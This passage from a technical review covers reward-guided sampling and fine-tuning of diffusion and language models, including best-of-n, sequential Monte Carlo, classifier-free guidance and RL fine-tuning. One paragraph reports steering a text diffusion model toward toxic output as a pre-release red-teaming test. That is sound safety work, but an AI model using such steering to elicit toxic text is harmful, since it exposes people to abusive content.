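If the reward model is imperfect, the reweighted distribution may not be the best target. Huang, Block and colleagues studied how to choose among samples using a reward model whose scores are close to the true reward on typical base samples (*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, 2025). Drawing more samples gives best-of-n more chances to find a good response, but also more chances to find one that the reward model overrates. They proved that even with the best choice of n, best-of-n can fall short of the highest average true reward that any method could guarantee.

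Their alternative multiplies each base probability by (r(x) − λ)/β, or by zero where that is negative, and chooses λ so that the probabilities sum to one. The multiplier grows linearly with the reward instead of exponentially. For the four images at β = 1, λ is −0.25 and the probabilities are about 0.13, 0.38, 0.34 and 0.16. Rejection sampling from this distribution takes on the order of R/β draws, where R is the range of the reward, whereas rejection sampling from the usual reweighted distribution can take on the order of exp(R/β). With R = 3 and β = 0.1, that is 30 draws compared with about 10¹³ in the worst case.

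Huang and colleagues tested the method on Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, with three sets of questions and four reward models. It improved accuracy more than best-of-n did in 8 of the 12 combinations, though many of the differences were within the margin of error. On grade-school maths with the weakest reward model, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6 percent and the new method raised it by 0.9 percent. However, they chose the best β for their method while fixing n at 8,192 for best-of-n, far more draws than most developers would use.

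Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reached a more favourable conclusion about best-of-n. They measured success by win rate, the share of comparisons in which the chosen response beats a base response, and the reward model's error by how often it misranks a pair of base samples. By these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, and the method of Huang and colleagues can be much worse.

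The two results are compatible, because a rare, terrible response can greatly lower the average reward but barely changes the win rate. Win rate seems a reasonable measure of how images look, which people mostly judge by comparing them. It suits safety less well, since a single failure may matter more than many small wins.

### Selection by different image scorers

Image experiments also show how much the result depends on the scorer. *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (2025) searched over random starting noises, using 96 times the compute of generating one image ordinarily. Choosing images by a given scorer mainly raised the average on that scorer. Images chosen by an aesthetic score averaged 6.38 on that score and 0.99 on ImageReward, while images chosen by ImageReward averaged 5.81 on the aesthetic score and 1.58 on ImageReward.

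The gains can also come early. In *Flash-BoN* (2026), selection by ImageReward raised the average ImageReward score from 0.33 to about 1.22 within the first batch of candidates, and the rest of a five-minute search added almost nothing. The chosen images tended towards one narrow style regardless of the prompt.

Best-of-n also uses as much computation on poor candidates as on good ones. *Test-Time Scaling of Text-to-Image Flow Matching Models with Noise-Rejuvenated Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) compared best-of-4 on Stable Diffusion 3 with a method that selects among partial images during generation. With 200 network evaluations each, selecting during generation consistently did better than best-of-4 on two benchmarks.

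## Steering while the sample is being generated

Steering during generation uses the reward to change the probabilities of individual steps, so it is not limited to images that the base model happens to finish. The exact change depends on the value function,

V_t(x_t) = log E[exp(r(x)/β) | x_t],

where x_t is the partial sample at step t and the average E runs over the finished samples x that the base model would make from it.

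### Exact steering with a known value function

To steer a language model exactly, the sampler multiplies the probability of each possible next token by exp(V) for the text including that token, then rescales. In the earlier example of two-word texts, the openings A and B had average weights of 2 and 3. Those averages are exp(V), so the base probabilities of one half each become 40 and 60 percent. Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*, write the rule in a form that covers language models and diffusion models alike:

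p_β(next | current) = p_base(next | current) · exp(V(next) − V(current)).

Over a whole run, the values of the intermediate states cancel, because each one appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. This leaves exp(r(x)/β)/Z, the factor in the reweighted distribution.

In a diffusion model the steps are small, so the multiplication becomes a push in a particular direction. The unsteered sampler follows the score, which is the gradient of the log probability of the noisy image. Under the reweighted distribution, a noisy image x_t has probability p_t(x_t) · exp(V_t(x_t))/Z, where p_t is its probability under the base model. Taking the logarithm and then the gradient removes Z and gives

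steered score = base score + ∇V_t(x_t).

*Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation* (Ouyang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proves this identity and derives a corresponding one for the velocity of flow-matching models.

When the finished image depends on the starting noise, exact steering must also reweight the starting noises by exp(V). The sampler in *Meta Flow Maps enable scalable reward alignment* (Potaptchik, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) adds enough fresh noise during generation to remove this dependence, so the starting noise can keep its ordinary distribution.

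### Why the value is hard to estimate

Suppose a half-finished image is equally likely to lead to a reward of 0 or 4. At β = 1, its value is log((1 + e⁴)/2), or about 3.33, while its average reward is only 2. A second half-finished image always leads to a reward of 3, so its value is 3. Exact steering ranks the first image higher, but a sampler that used average rewards would rank the second higher. The difference shrinks when β is large compared with the spread of the rewards. At β = 10, the value of the first image is 0.22, and its average reward divided by β is 0.20.

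The usual shortcut is to score the network's blurry estimate of the clean image instead of using either number. If the cat could still end up on the left or the right, that estimate shows two faint cats, and a reward model trained on sharp pictures might give it almost any score.

Finishing the image several times and averaging exp(r/β) gives the right value with enough completions, but it can miss rare, high rewards. If 1 percent of the completions have a reward of 10 and the rest have 0, the value at β = 1, which is the log of the average, is about 5.4. A batch of 100 completions contains no high reward 37 percent of the time, and the estimate is then zero.

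### Gradient guidance

Gradient guidance replaces V with the score of the predicted clean image. At each step, the sampler predicts the clean image, scores it, and computes the gradient of that score with respect to the noisy image. It then multiplies this gradient by a chosen strength and adds the result to the base model's score function. Diffusion posterior sampling and universal guidance are well-known methods of this kind.

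A one-dimensional case shows the error. Suppose the finished sample is a single number, normally distributed around the prediction m with variance v, and the reward is −(x − c)²/2 with β = 1. The exact value is then

V = −(m − c)²/(2(1 + v)) − ½ log(1 + v),

whereas the shortcut gives −(m − c)²/2. If v stays the same as m changes, the shortcut's gradient is 1 + v times too large. Early in generation, when v might be 3, the sampler would push four times too hard towards c. The error disappears as the noise does, but by then the layout of an image is usually fixed.

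Potaptchik and colleagues tested diffusion posterior sampling on handwritten digits, using a reward that made the target a mixture of digits in known proportions. The method produced far too many of the most common digit.

With image rewards, a gradient can also raise a neural network's score through changes that people see as defects. Ouyang and colleagues steered towards higher PickScore values with the prompt "a 3D rendering of a cockatoo wearing sunglasses". Weak guidance changed almost nothing, and strong guidance produced obvious artefacts.

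In tests by Kim and colleagues on Stable Diffusion 1.5, universal guidance raised the average ImageReward score from about 0 to 0.33, but GenEval accuracy fell from 42.6 to 35.5 percent. Generating four images took 58 seconds instead of 7, because the gradient has to pass back through both the reward model and the generator.

### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo needs no gradient. It runs K partial samples, called particles, side by side and repeats three operations:

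1. **Propose.** Move every particle forward by one or more denoising steps.
2. **Weight.** Give each particle the weight exp(new estimated value − old estimated value).
3. **Resample.** Draw K particles with replacement, in proportion to their weights, and continue from these copies.

At the end, the true reward divided by β replaces the estimated value.

Suppose four particles started with equal estimated values, and their estimates are now 0, 1, 2 and 3. Their weights are 1, 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1, so the best particle receives 2.6 copies on average and the worst receives 0.13. The effective sample size is about 2.1.

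The method tolerates poor estimates of V because they cancel over a whole run, as the exact values do. Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*, call their version Feynman–Kac steering and allow any weights whose product over the run equals exp(r(x)/β). One option uses the change in estimated reward, as above. Another uses the highest estimated reward so far, with a correction at the last step. Every such choice gives the reweighted distribution exactly with infinitely many particles, but a bad choice can discard good images early when there are few particles.

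Twisting changes the proposals as well as the weights. The twisted diffusion sampler, introduced in 2023, uses gradient guidance to propose each step. It then multiplies the particle's weight by the step's probability under the base model divided by its probability under the guided sampler. With enough particles, this reweighting corrects the bias from guidance.

For a language model, twisting multiplies each next-token probability by a learned estimate of exp(V). If the estimate is exact, all the particles have equal weights. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows this for the general method. In the example of two-word texts, the exact sampler writes B followed by its rare continuation 42 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for the base model. Dividing the text's weight of 21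 by the ratio of these probabilities, 0.42/0.05, gives 2.5, which is Z. Every other text also gives 2.5, so the particles' weights are equal.

Singhal and colleagues describe two ways to obtain such estimates for language models. One restricts the reward to what can be determined from a fixed number of further tokens, and the other trains a network to average over all possible continuations.

### What goes wrong with few particles

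Most users have enough compute for four to a few dozen particles. If good images are rare under the base model, most or all of the particles may be heading towards poor ones before the weights take effect. One particle may then have nearly all the weight, so the others contribute almost nothing. In a two-dimensional test by Potaptchik and colleagues, the twisted diffusion sampler with 4,096 particles was less accurate than their method, which used as few as two to four simulated completions per step.

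Resampling also reduces the number of starting noises that the finished images descend from. Each round copies some particles and deletes others, so the images may all descend from one or two starting noises. This would happen even if the reward had no effect. With four particles of equal weight and four rounds of independent draws, any two final particles share a starting noise with probability 1 − (3/4)⁴, or 68 percent. Kim and colleagues show sets of four steered images that look almost the same and vary much less in layout than the base model's images.

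The starting noises themselves may be poor. *Parallel Tempering Initial Sampling in Inference-Time Reward Alignment* (Oh, Kim and Lee, 2026) studies prompts with strict requirements, such as a person on top of a car. If only a share ε of starting noises lead to a high predicted reward, the number of particles needed to include one of them grows roughly as 1/ε. If ε is one in a thousand, four particles include a good starting noise only 0.4 percent of the time.

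Oh and colleagues conclude that even perfect steering later in the run cannot make up for bad starting noise. This conclusion is too strong for samplers like the one in *Meta Flow Maps*, where fresh noise erases the influence of the starting noise. It is more plausible for deterministic samplers and for models that generate an image in a few steps.

### Feynman–Kac steering against fine-tuned models

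Singhal and colleagues steered four versions of Stable Diffusion with ImageReward, using four particles and resampling every 20 steps of the 100-step denoising process. They compared the results with publicly available models that other developers had fine-tuned with reinforcement learning (DDPO) or on pairs of preferred and rejected images (DPO). The table gives GenEval scores.

| Generator | One image | One image, fine-tuned model | Best-of-4 | Feynman–Kac steering, 4 particles |
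|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.441 | 0.437 (DDPO) | 0.546 | 0.549 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.448 | 0.467 (DPO) | 0.524 | 0.546 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.510 | not tested | 0.617 | 0.629 |
| SDXL | 0.557 | 0.581 (DPO) | 0.635 | 0.649 |

With steering, Stable Diffusion 2.1 (0.8 billion parameters) scored higher than the fine-tuned SDXL (2.6 billion) and took less time, 9.1 seconds against 11.5. However, the steered score is for the best of four particles, while each fine-tuned model produced one image. Best-of-4 alone accounts for 77 to 97 percent of the improvement over a single base image. Fine-tuning and steering also work well together, and steering the fine-tuned SDXL gave 0.676, the highest score in the study.

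The experiment measured quality, so it doesn't show whether the images followed the reweighted distribution. The researchers set β to 0.1, which gives a particle about 22,000 times the weight of one that scores one ImageReward point lower. Resampling at that temperature in effect keeps only the highest-scoring particle. Returning only the best final particle moves the output further from the reweighted distribution.

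Later comparisons found a smaller advantage over best-of-n, and sometimes none. Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a similar setup. Kim and colleagues tried both DDIM with 50 steps and DDPM, which adds fresh noise, with 100 steps. The numbers below are ImageReward scores for the best of four images. Kim and colleagues used different prompts from the other two groups, so scores are comparable only within a row.

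| Study | Generator and sampler | Best-of-4 | Feynman–Kac steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singhal and colleagues | SD 1.5, DDIM with fresh noise | 0.737 | 0.898 |
| Wang and colleagues | SD 1.5, DDIM | 0.750 | 0.718 |
| Kim and colleagues | SD 1.5, DDIM | 0.682 | 0.636 |
| Kim and colleagues | SD 1.5, DDPM | 0.742 | 0.826 |
| Singhal and colleagues | SDXL, DDIM with fresh noise | 1.236 | 1.298 |
| Kim and colleagues | SDXL, DDIM | 1.140 | 1.093 |
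| Kim and colleagues | SDXL, DDPM | 1.228 | 1.264 |

Whether the sampler adds fresh noise may explain part of the pattern. DDIM is usually deterministic. When it is, two copies of a particle become the same image, so resampling only reduces the number of distinct candidates. This doesn't obviously explain the result of Wang and colleagues, who describe their sampler settings as consistent with the original ones.

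Steering has a clearer advantage when the desired output is rare. Singhal and colleagues also steered a text diffusion model towards toxic language, a test meant to help developers find dangerous behaviour before release. With eight particles, the share of toxic texts rose from 0.3 to 64.7 percent. Best-of-8 could not have exceeded 2.4 percent, even with a perfect classifier.

### Better estimates of the value

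Several methods from 2026 try to replace the score of the blurry prediction with something closer to V. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* joins the early layers of a diffusion model, which can read noisy images, to the later layers of a reward model. A linear fit finds the pair of layers whose features match best. After a short training run, the combined network predicts a clean image's reward from a noisy version of it. For CLIP and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the training took about 10 hours on one GPU. Diffusion posterior sampling ran 3.7 times as fast with this network and used half as much memory at its peak.

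The stitched network learns the average reward, so it would give the half-finished image whose possible rewards are 0 and 4 a value of 2 instead of 3.33. According to the paper, this made training more stable. The average is a reasonable approximation at high temperature, but at low temperature it undervalues partial images with a small chance of an excellent result.

Ouyang and colleagues train a network to predict exp(r/β). With a squared-error loss, the best possible prediction is exactly exp(V). But at low temperatures the targets become very uneven, so a few high-scoring images would dominate the training. For rewards between −2 and 2, exp(r/β) ranges from 0.14 to 7.4 at β = 1, but from about 2 × 10⁻⁹ to 4.85 × 10⁸ at β = 0.1.

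A Meta Flow Map is a generator trained to jump from a noisy image to a possible finished one in a single step. An extra noise input determines which one it produces. The sampler can therefore draw several finished images at every sampling step, average exp(r/β) over them, and differentiate the logarithm of that average to estimate ∇V.

Potaptchik and colleagues steered an ImageNet model to make better pictures of tabby cats, using three reward models one at a time. Even with one simulated image per step, their method achieved a higher average reward than best-of-1000 and used less than a hundredth as many network evaluations. But with only one image, the logarithm and the exponential cancel, so the sampler follows the gradient of the average reward instead of the gradient of V. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the method raises reward efficiently than that it samples accurately.

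The handwritten digits provide a better test of accuracy. The proportion of each digit approached its target as more images were simulated per step. Potaptchik and colleagues prove that the KL divergence from the target is at most C(1/K + 1/N), for K steps and N simulated images per step. C grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the bound gives little assurance for full-sized images.

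### Better proposals and starting points

Wang and colleagues address high-variance weights by learning the twist in stages. Each round runs the current twisted sampler, weights the resulting paths, and trains the next twist to make the high-weight paths more likely. If one path had nearly all the weight, the network would learn to copy it. To prevent this, the method raises the weights to a power below 1, chosen to keep each round's target within a fixed KL divergence of the current sampler. A power of one half, for example, turns weights of 1 and 100 into 1 and 10.

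On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the learned twist reached an ImageReward score of 0.979, compared with 0.945 for best-of-8 and 0.930 for Feynman–Kac steering with eight particles. All three methods generated eight paths in total. Best-of-8 did better on GenEval, scoring 0.670 against 0.601 for the learned twist. The learned twist did not improve prompt accuracy, which GenEval measures, as much as it improved ImageReward, the score it was trained on.

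Madhow and colleagues avoid shared ancestry by generating each sample separately, with rejection sampling at every step. The base model proposes a next state, and the sampler accepts it with probability exp(V − B), where B is an upper limit on V. The result is exact if the values are exact. But when rewards lie between −2 and 2, the average number of proposals per step can reach 55 at β = 1 and exceed 10¹⁷ at β = 0.1.

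They solve this by learning a separate baseline for each current state, which the next state's value rarely exceeds. States above the baseline are always accepted and so end up slightly too rare, but the sampler needs far fewer proposals. In a two-dimensional test, it matched the rewards of rejection sampling with 12.5 times fewer queries to the base model, and those of best-of-n with 7 times fewer. On LLaDA, a language model that generates text by diffusion, it needed 20 to 40 percent fewer queries than best-of-n for a fixed prompt.

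The guarantee depends on how accurately V is estimated. In the bound that Madhow and colleagues prove, errors in V are multiplied by up to e^(2B)/2, where B is the largest absolute reward divided by β. If the largest absolute reward is 2, that factor is about 27 at β = 1 and about 10^17 at β = 0.1.

Oh and colleagues use parallel tempering to avoid poor starting noises. Several Markov chains search for good noises at different temperatures, for instance 1, 2, 4 and 8 times β. The reward has little effect on the hotter chains, so they move freely. The coldest chain stays close to good noises but easily gets stuck, for example on a noise that puts only two of four objects in the right place. Every few steps, chains at neighbouring temperatures may swap noises. They always swap if the hotter chain's noise has the higher reward, and otherwise swap with a probability that falls as the difference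 in reward grows. The coldest chain then supplies the starting noises for sequential Monte Carlo.

This improved results over earlier methods when prompts specified a layout or a number of objects. The search still scores a clean image predicted from pure noise, so even chains that converge perfectly can sample from the wrong distribution of starting noises.

Kim and colleagues' Best-of-N Guidance keeps every particle. At selected steps, it predicts the clean image for each one, finds the prediction with the highest reward, and pulls the other particles towards it. With four particles on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the DDPM sampler, the best image had an ImageReward score of 0.894, compared with 0.826 for Feynman–Kac steering and 0.742 for best-of-4. The average score of all four images rose from about 0 to 0.51, and their GenEval accuracy rose from 42.6 to 51.1 percent. The method took about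 one second longer.

Kim and colleagues show that their rule is the limit, as β goes to zero, of an approximate method for sampling from the reweighted distribution. The rule therefore has no temperature at which it would sample exactly from that distribution. Users control its strength by choosing how many steps to guide, and guiding more steps makes the images more alike.

### A worst-case limit

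Gupta, Jalal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* that no algorithm can make steering both fast and accurate in every case, if a basic assumption of cryptography holds. In their problem, an algorithm is given a diffusion model and a noisy measurement of an unknown sample, such as a blurred photograph, and must draw samples from the model's distribution conditional on that measurement. This is the reweighted distribution at β = 1, where the reward is the log probability of the measurement given the sample.

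The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Suppose a base model produces a random string together with the output of a one-way function on that string. Sampling from this model is easy because the function is easy to compute. But if the measurement reveals only the output, a correct sampler has to find a string that produces it, which means reversing the function. The theorem shows that there are cases where every algorithm takes more than polynomial time, even when a network of moderate size can represent the base model's score and the measurement is linear with Gaussian noise. Under the stronger assumption that some one-way functions take exponential time to reverse, simple rejection sampling is close to the best possible method.

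The result complements the coin-flip theorem of Moitra and colleagues. Here the puzzle is built into the base model and the measurement is simple, whereas in their theorem the puzzle was built into the reward and the base model was trivial. In both cases, a fast way to compute V would make sampling fast, so V must be hard to compute too.

Like the coin-flip theorem, this theorem concerns a contrived worst case and leaves open whether accurate steering is feasible for ordinary prompts and rewards. It also doesn't rule out a fast method that raises the average reward, which is a weaker requirement than sampling correctly.

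### Classifier-free guidance

Most text-to-image models already use a form of steering, even without a reward model. In classifier-free guidance, the network estimates the score twice at each step, once with the prompt c and once without it. The sampler then exaggerates the difference:

guided score = (1 − γ) · score without prompt + γ · score with prompt,

where γ is usually well above 1. The formula suggests that the finished images follow a distribution proportional to

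p(x | c)^γ · p(x)^(1−γ), or equivalently p(x) · p(c | x)^γ.

This would be a reweighted distribution with log p(c | x) as the reward and β = 1/γ, but in general the sampler does not draw samples from it.

The error is again in the value function. Exact steering needs log E[p(c | x)^γ | x_t], which raises the probability that each finished image fits the prompt to the power γ and then averages. Classifier-free guidance averages first and uses γ · log E[p(c | x) | x_t]. Suppose γ is 2 and a half-finished image is equally likely to lead to a picture that fits the prompt with probability 0.9 or one that fits with probability 0.1. Its correct weight is (0.81 + 0.01)/2, or 0.41, but guidance gives it 0.5², or 0.25. A half-finished image that always leads to a picture with probability 0.6 gets 0.36 from both methods, so guidance favours it over the first image, while exact steering would favour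 the first.

*Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Gibbs-like Guidance* (2025) identifies the missing term as γ − 1 times a Rényi divergence, which measures how much the prompt changes the distribution of finished images still possible from x_t. The term shrinks as the noise disappears, but by then the early steps have sent too many samples in some directions and too few in others.

Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, give an example with two well-separated clusters, one for each prompt. The target in the formula is then almost the same as the ordinary distribution for the prompt, a bell curve centred on one cluster. Neither guided DDIM nor guided DDPM produced that bell curve, even with exact scores and therefore no network error. According to *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026),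 Bradley and Nakkiran's analysis also shows that the two samplers produce different distributions.

This affects what "base model" means in the steering experiments. Singhal and colleagues set the guidance strength to 7.5 in their image tests, so their p_base is the distribution the guided sampler produces. Changing the guidance strength or the sampler changes p_base, and therefore the target, even if the network and the reward stay the same.

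## Fine-tuning a model to score higher

A developer can fine-tune the generator instead of steering each sample, so that ordinary sampling produces higher-scoring images. Most methods fall into four families, which differ in what they learn from and in the distribution that fully successful training would reach.

### Back-propagating the reward

The most direct approach treats the generator and the reward model as a single calculation. It needs a set of prompts and a differentiable reward model. The algorithm generates an image, scores it, calculates how each of the generator's weights affected the score, and adjusts the weights to raise the score. ReFL, DRaFT and AlignProp, all from 2023, work this way. Xu and colleagues introduced ReFL together with ImageReward.

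Backpropagating the reward gradient through every denoising step takes a lot of memory, and the gradient can explode over many steps. *DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes reward backpropagation as highly effective but limited to differentiable rewards and to the last, least noisy steps. The early steps usually fix an image's layout, so this training probably changes style and detail more than composition.

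In its basic form, fine-tuning maximises the average reward with no KL penalty. Suppose a generator turns a random number z, drawn from a standard normal distribution, into the output m + s·z. The base model has m = 0 and s = 1, and the reward is −(x − 1)². The average reward is then −(m − 1)² − s², so training moves m to 1 and shrinks s to zero, and every z produces the same output. By contrast, the reweighted distribution at β = 1 has a mean of 2/3 and a standard deviation of 0.58.

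### Policy gradients

Policy gradients need only the reward's value, so the scorer can be, for example, a program that counts objects. After scoring an image, the algorithm makes the denoising steps that led to it more likely if the score was good and less likely if the score was bad. When the sampler adds fresh noise at each step, the step's result follows a Gaussian distribution, so its probability is easy to compute, unlike the probability of the finished image.

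Two methods from 2023 applied this idea to diffusion models. DDPO maximises the average reward alone, so its optimum is again the top-scoring image. DPOK adds a KL penalty measured along the whole denoising path. In *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping*, Anil, Haque and colleagues (2026) point out that this path penalty is an upper bound on the KL divergence between the distributions of finished images. They add that it can cause initial-noise bias, the error left when the starting noise keeps its old distribution.

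*Flow-GRPO* extends the approach to flow-matching models. For each prompt, it generates a group of images and gives each one an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes the steps that led to images with positive advantages more likely, but limits how far each update can go, and a KL penalty keeps the model close to the base model. Using 10 denoising steps per image instead of the usual 40 made training more than four times as fast without lowering the final reward.

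Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval accuracy rose from 63 to 95 percent. Some of the skill transferred to new cases. After training on prompts with two to four objects, the model drew five or six objects correctly 48 percent of the time, up from 13 percent.

DiffusionNFT doesn't use the step probabilities. It generates images with any sampler and converts each reward to a number between 0 and 1, where 0.5 is the average for that prompt. It then adds noise to the finished images, as in ordinary training, and trains the network to move towards the high-reward images and away from the low-reward ones. Zheng and colleagues found that the reward collapsed almost at once if they trained only on moving towards the high-reward images. The full method raised GenEval accuracy from 24 to 98 percent in about 1,000 iterations, while Flow-GRPO needed more than 5,000 to reach 95 percent. The starting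 figure is low because they turned off classifier-free guidance. The same base model scores 63 percent with guidance on.

DiffusionNFT can also be unstable. *DiffusionART* (Wan, Chen et al., 2026) traces this instability to DiffusionNFT's training target, which assumes that the network's velocities match those implied by the images it generates, but they differ. The high-reward half of the objective trains the network to reduce this difference, while the low-reward half trains it to increase the difference, and the two effects cancel only partly.

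DiffusionART computes the covariance between rewards and images for each prompt, which is roughly the direction from worse images to better ones. It then adds this direction to the velocity at every step the sampler took. On FLUX.1-dev, a model with 12 billion parameters, it reached a GenEval score of 0.968, compared with 0.849 for DiffusionNFT. However, the researchers ran DiffusionNFT with settings from a smaller model and did not retune them. DiffusionART also adds the same direction for every image from a prompt, so a single update cannot favour two different kinds of good image separately.

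### Learning from preference pairs

Diffusion-DPO needs no separate reward model. It takes pairs of images in which people preferred one to the other, and it builds on a rearrangement of the formula for the reweighted distribution:

r(x) = β log [p_β(x)/p_base(x)] + β log Z.

For two images made for the same prompt, the last term cancels. Replacing p_β with the model q that is in training, and putting the difference in rewards into the Bradley–Terry formula, gives

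P(a beats b) = sigmoid( β log [q(a)/p_base(a)] − β log [q(b)/p_base(b)] ).

Training adjusts q until these probabilities fit the votes. If people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and q is flexible enough, the best fit is exactly p_β. For example, if 75 percent of people prefer a to b, the trained model should multiply the base model's odds of a over b by 3 at β = 1, and by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, at β = 0.1. If everyone prefers a, no finite factor is large enough. Many datasets have only one vote per pair, so a very flexible network could keep increasing the odds for as long as it was trained.

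Diffusion models pose another obstacle because q(x) is hard to compute. Diffusion-DPO replaces it with a bound based on how well the network removes noise from each image. Zheng and colleagues argue that such approximations introduce a systematic error, so even perfect training would only approximate p_β.

Singhal and colleagues found that fine-tuning on preference pairs raised GenEval scores by only about 0.02, while choosing the best of four images from the base model raised them by nearly 0.08. GenEval is a hard test for this kind of fine-tuning, though, because voters seem to care more about how an image looks than about missing objects.

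### Imitating selected samples

The fourth family generates samples, selects good ones and trains on them as if they were real images. RAFT (2023) keeps the highest-scoring samples in each batch. Anil and colleagues show that selected samples always follow a reweighted distribution, though not necessarily the one for the original reward. Rejection sampling at temperature β gives exactly p_β. Keeping the best of four weights each image by F³, where F is the share of base images that score lower, so a median image counts one eighth as much as the best.

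The strength of this kind of selection depends on the fraction of samples the developer keeps, not on β or the scale of the reward. Keeping the top K of M samples makes any image at most M/K times as likely as before, so the KL divergence after one round is at most log(M/K), or about 2.3 nats for the top 10 of 100.

Anil and colleagues' variant, P-GRAFT, fine-tunes only the earlier, noisier steps and uses the base model to finish the image. They argue that the function the network has to learn is simpler at high noise. The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 2 after training on prompts from GenAI-Bench with the top 10 of 100 samples. VQAScore, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, was both the reward and the test metric.

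| Model | GenAI-Bench | T2I-CompBench++ | GenEval prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 66.9 | 69.2 | 73.5 |
| SDXL, not fine-tuned | 69.7 | 73.0 | 73.9 |
| DDPO | 65.7 | 68.0 | 72.1 |
| Selected samples, all steps (GRAFT) | 70.5 | 75.7 | 79.9 |
| Selected samples, first three quarters of the steps (P-GRAFT) | 71.9 | 76.1 | 81.0 |

DDPO scored below the base model even though it used more samples and computation, and neither new settings nor a KL penalty helped much. Others have had more success with DDPO, so this result may be due more to the difficulty of tuning it than to its limits.

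Leaving the last steps to the base model also changes the target. In the two-word example, this would be like learning to open with B 60 percent of the time but leaving the second word to the base model. The rare, high-weight text would appear 6 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent under the exact target. The difference should be smaller for images if the last quarter of the steps settles only fine detail.

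A related method, reward-weighted regression, keeps every sample but weights it by exp(r/β) in training. One perfect round gives p_β. Online versions then sample from the new model and repeat. *Fine-tuning Flow Matching Generative Models with Intermediate Feedback* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) shows that every round multiplies the probabilities by the weights again, so n rounds at temperature β amount to one round at β/n. In the four-image example with β = 1, the model would produce image 4 more than 99.9 percent of the time after ten rounds. DiffusionNFT and DiffusionART also start each round from the current model, so adding rounds has a similar effect there.

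### Training without a KL penalty

Without a KL penalty, a developer who wants some variety has to stop training early, and the result depends on when training stops. In the one-dimensional example, the standard deviation s equals 1 − m throughout training, where m is the mean. When the mean reaches the target's 2/3, the standard deviation has fallen to 0.33, compared with the target's 0.58. If training stops when the average reward matches the target's, the standard deviation is 0.47 and the KL divergence from the base model is 0.50 nats, compared with 0.44 for the target. This distribution is fairly close to the target, but no stopping point matches the target exactly.

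The difference can be much larger with real image generators. *Flow-GRPO* compares training with and without the penalty on three rewards. The last two columns show automatic scores on a separate set of prompts, where the base model gets 4.07 for image quality and 0.87 on ImageReward.

| Reward used in training | KL penalty | Task score (base model) | Image quality | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
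| GenEval | No | 0.95 (0.63) | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| GenEval | Yes | 0.95 (0.63) | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Text rendering | No | 0.93 (0.59) | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Text rendering | Yes | 0.92 (0.59) | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | No | 23.41 (21.72) | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 (21.72) | 4.22 | 1.28 |

The penalty barely reduced task performance, although training took longer. With PickScore, the quality measures hardly differed with and without the penalty, but without it the model's outputs converged on one style, and different starting noises produced nearly the same picture.

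Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study how the probabilities move during such training. For a model that chooses directly among a list of outcomes, they prove that

d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i·a_i − p_j·a_j,

where a_i is the outcome's advantage, its reward minus the current average. Their abstract describes the log-ratio as changing linearly with the difference in reward. If it did, training would pass through the exact reweighted distributions, with β falling over time. But in the theorem, each advantage is multiplied by the outcome's own probability, which favours outcomes that are already common.

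At the start of training in the four-image example, the products are 0.1875 for image 3 and 0.1125 for image 4. Image 4 therefore becomes less likely relative to image 3 at first, although it has the highest reward and would eventually become the most likely image. When two outcomes have the same positive advantage, the more common one becomes even more likely relative to the other.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable, even among equally good outcomes, but in their equation this collapse slows as training succeeds. Suppose two outcomes have a reward of 1 and all others have 0. The advantage of the good outcomes equals the share of failures, so it shrinks as failures become rare. Once they are rare, the ratio between the two good outcomes' probabilities grows by at most about the factor by which the share of failures shrinks. In practice, chance differences between small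 batches may contribute more to collapse. The theorem doesn't cover training with a KL penalty, whose optimum keeps equally good outputs in the same proportions as in the base model.

The correction divides each reward by the outcome's current frequency, which cancels the advantage of common outcomes. Training then converges to probabilities proportional to the rewards. For the four images, with rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the probabilities are 0, 17, 33 and 50 percent. This distribution differs from p_β because it doesn't depend on the base model. It also changes if a constant is added to every reward. Adding 1, for example, gives 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent. This is awkward for reward models trained on votes, because the overall level of their scores is arbitrary.

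The correction worked well on problems with many valid answers. With a language model of 4 billion parameters, it raised the share of valid answers found from 16 to 44 percent for causal graphs, from 32 to 90 percent for three-dimensional block structures and from 10 to 61 percent for logical expressions. The corrected share for causal graphs ranged from 18 to 44 percent, depending on the group size and a cap on the correction.

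The method estimates frequencies by counting repeats within a group of samples. Generated images almost never repeat exactly, so each would get the same estimated frequency and the correction would have no effect. To use the method on images, a developer would first have to sort them into kinds.

### Biased gradients from the KL penalty

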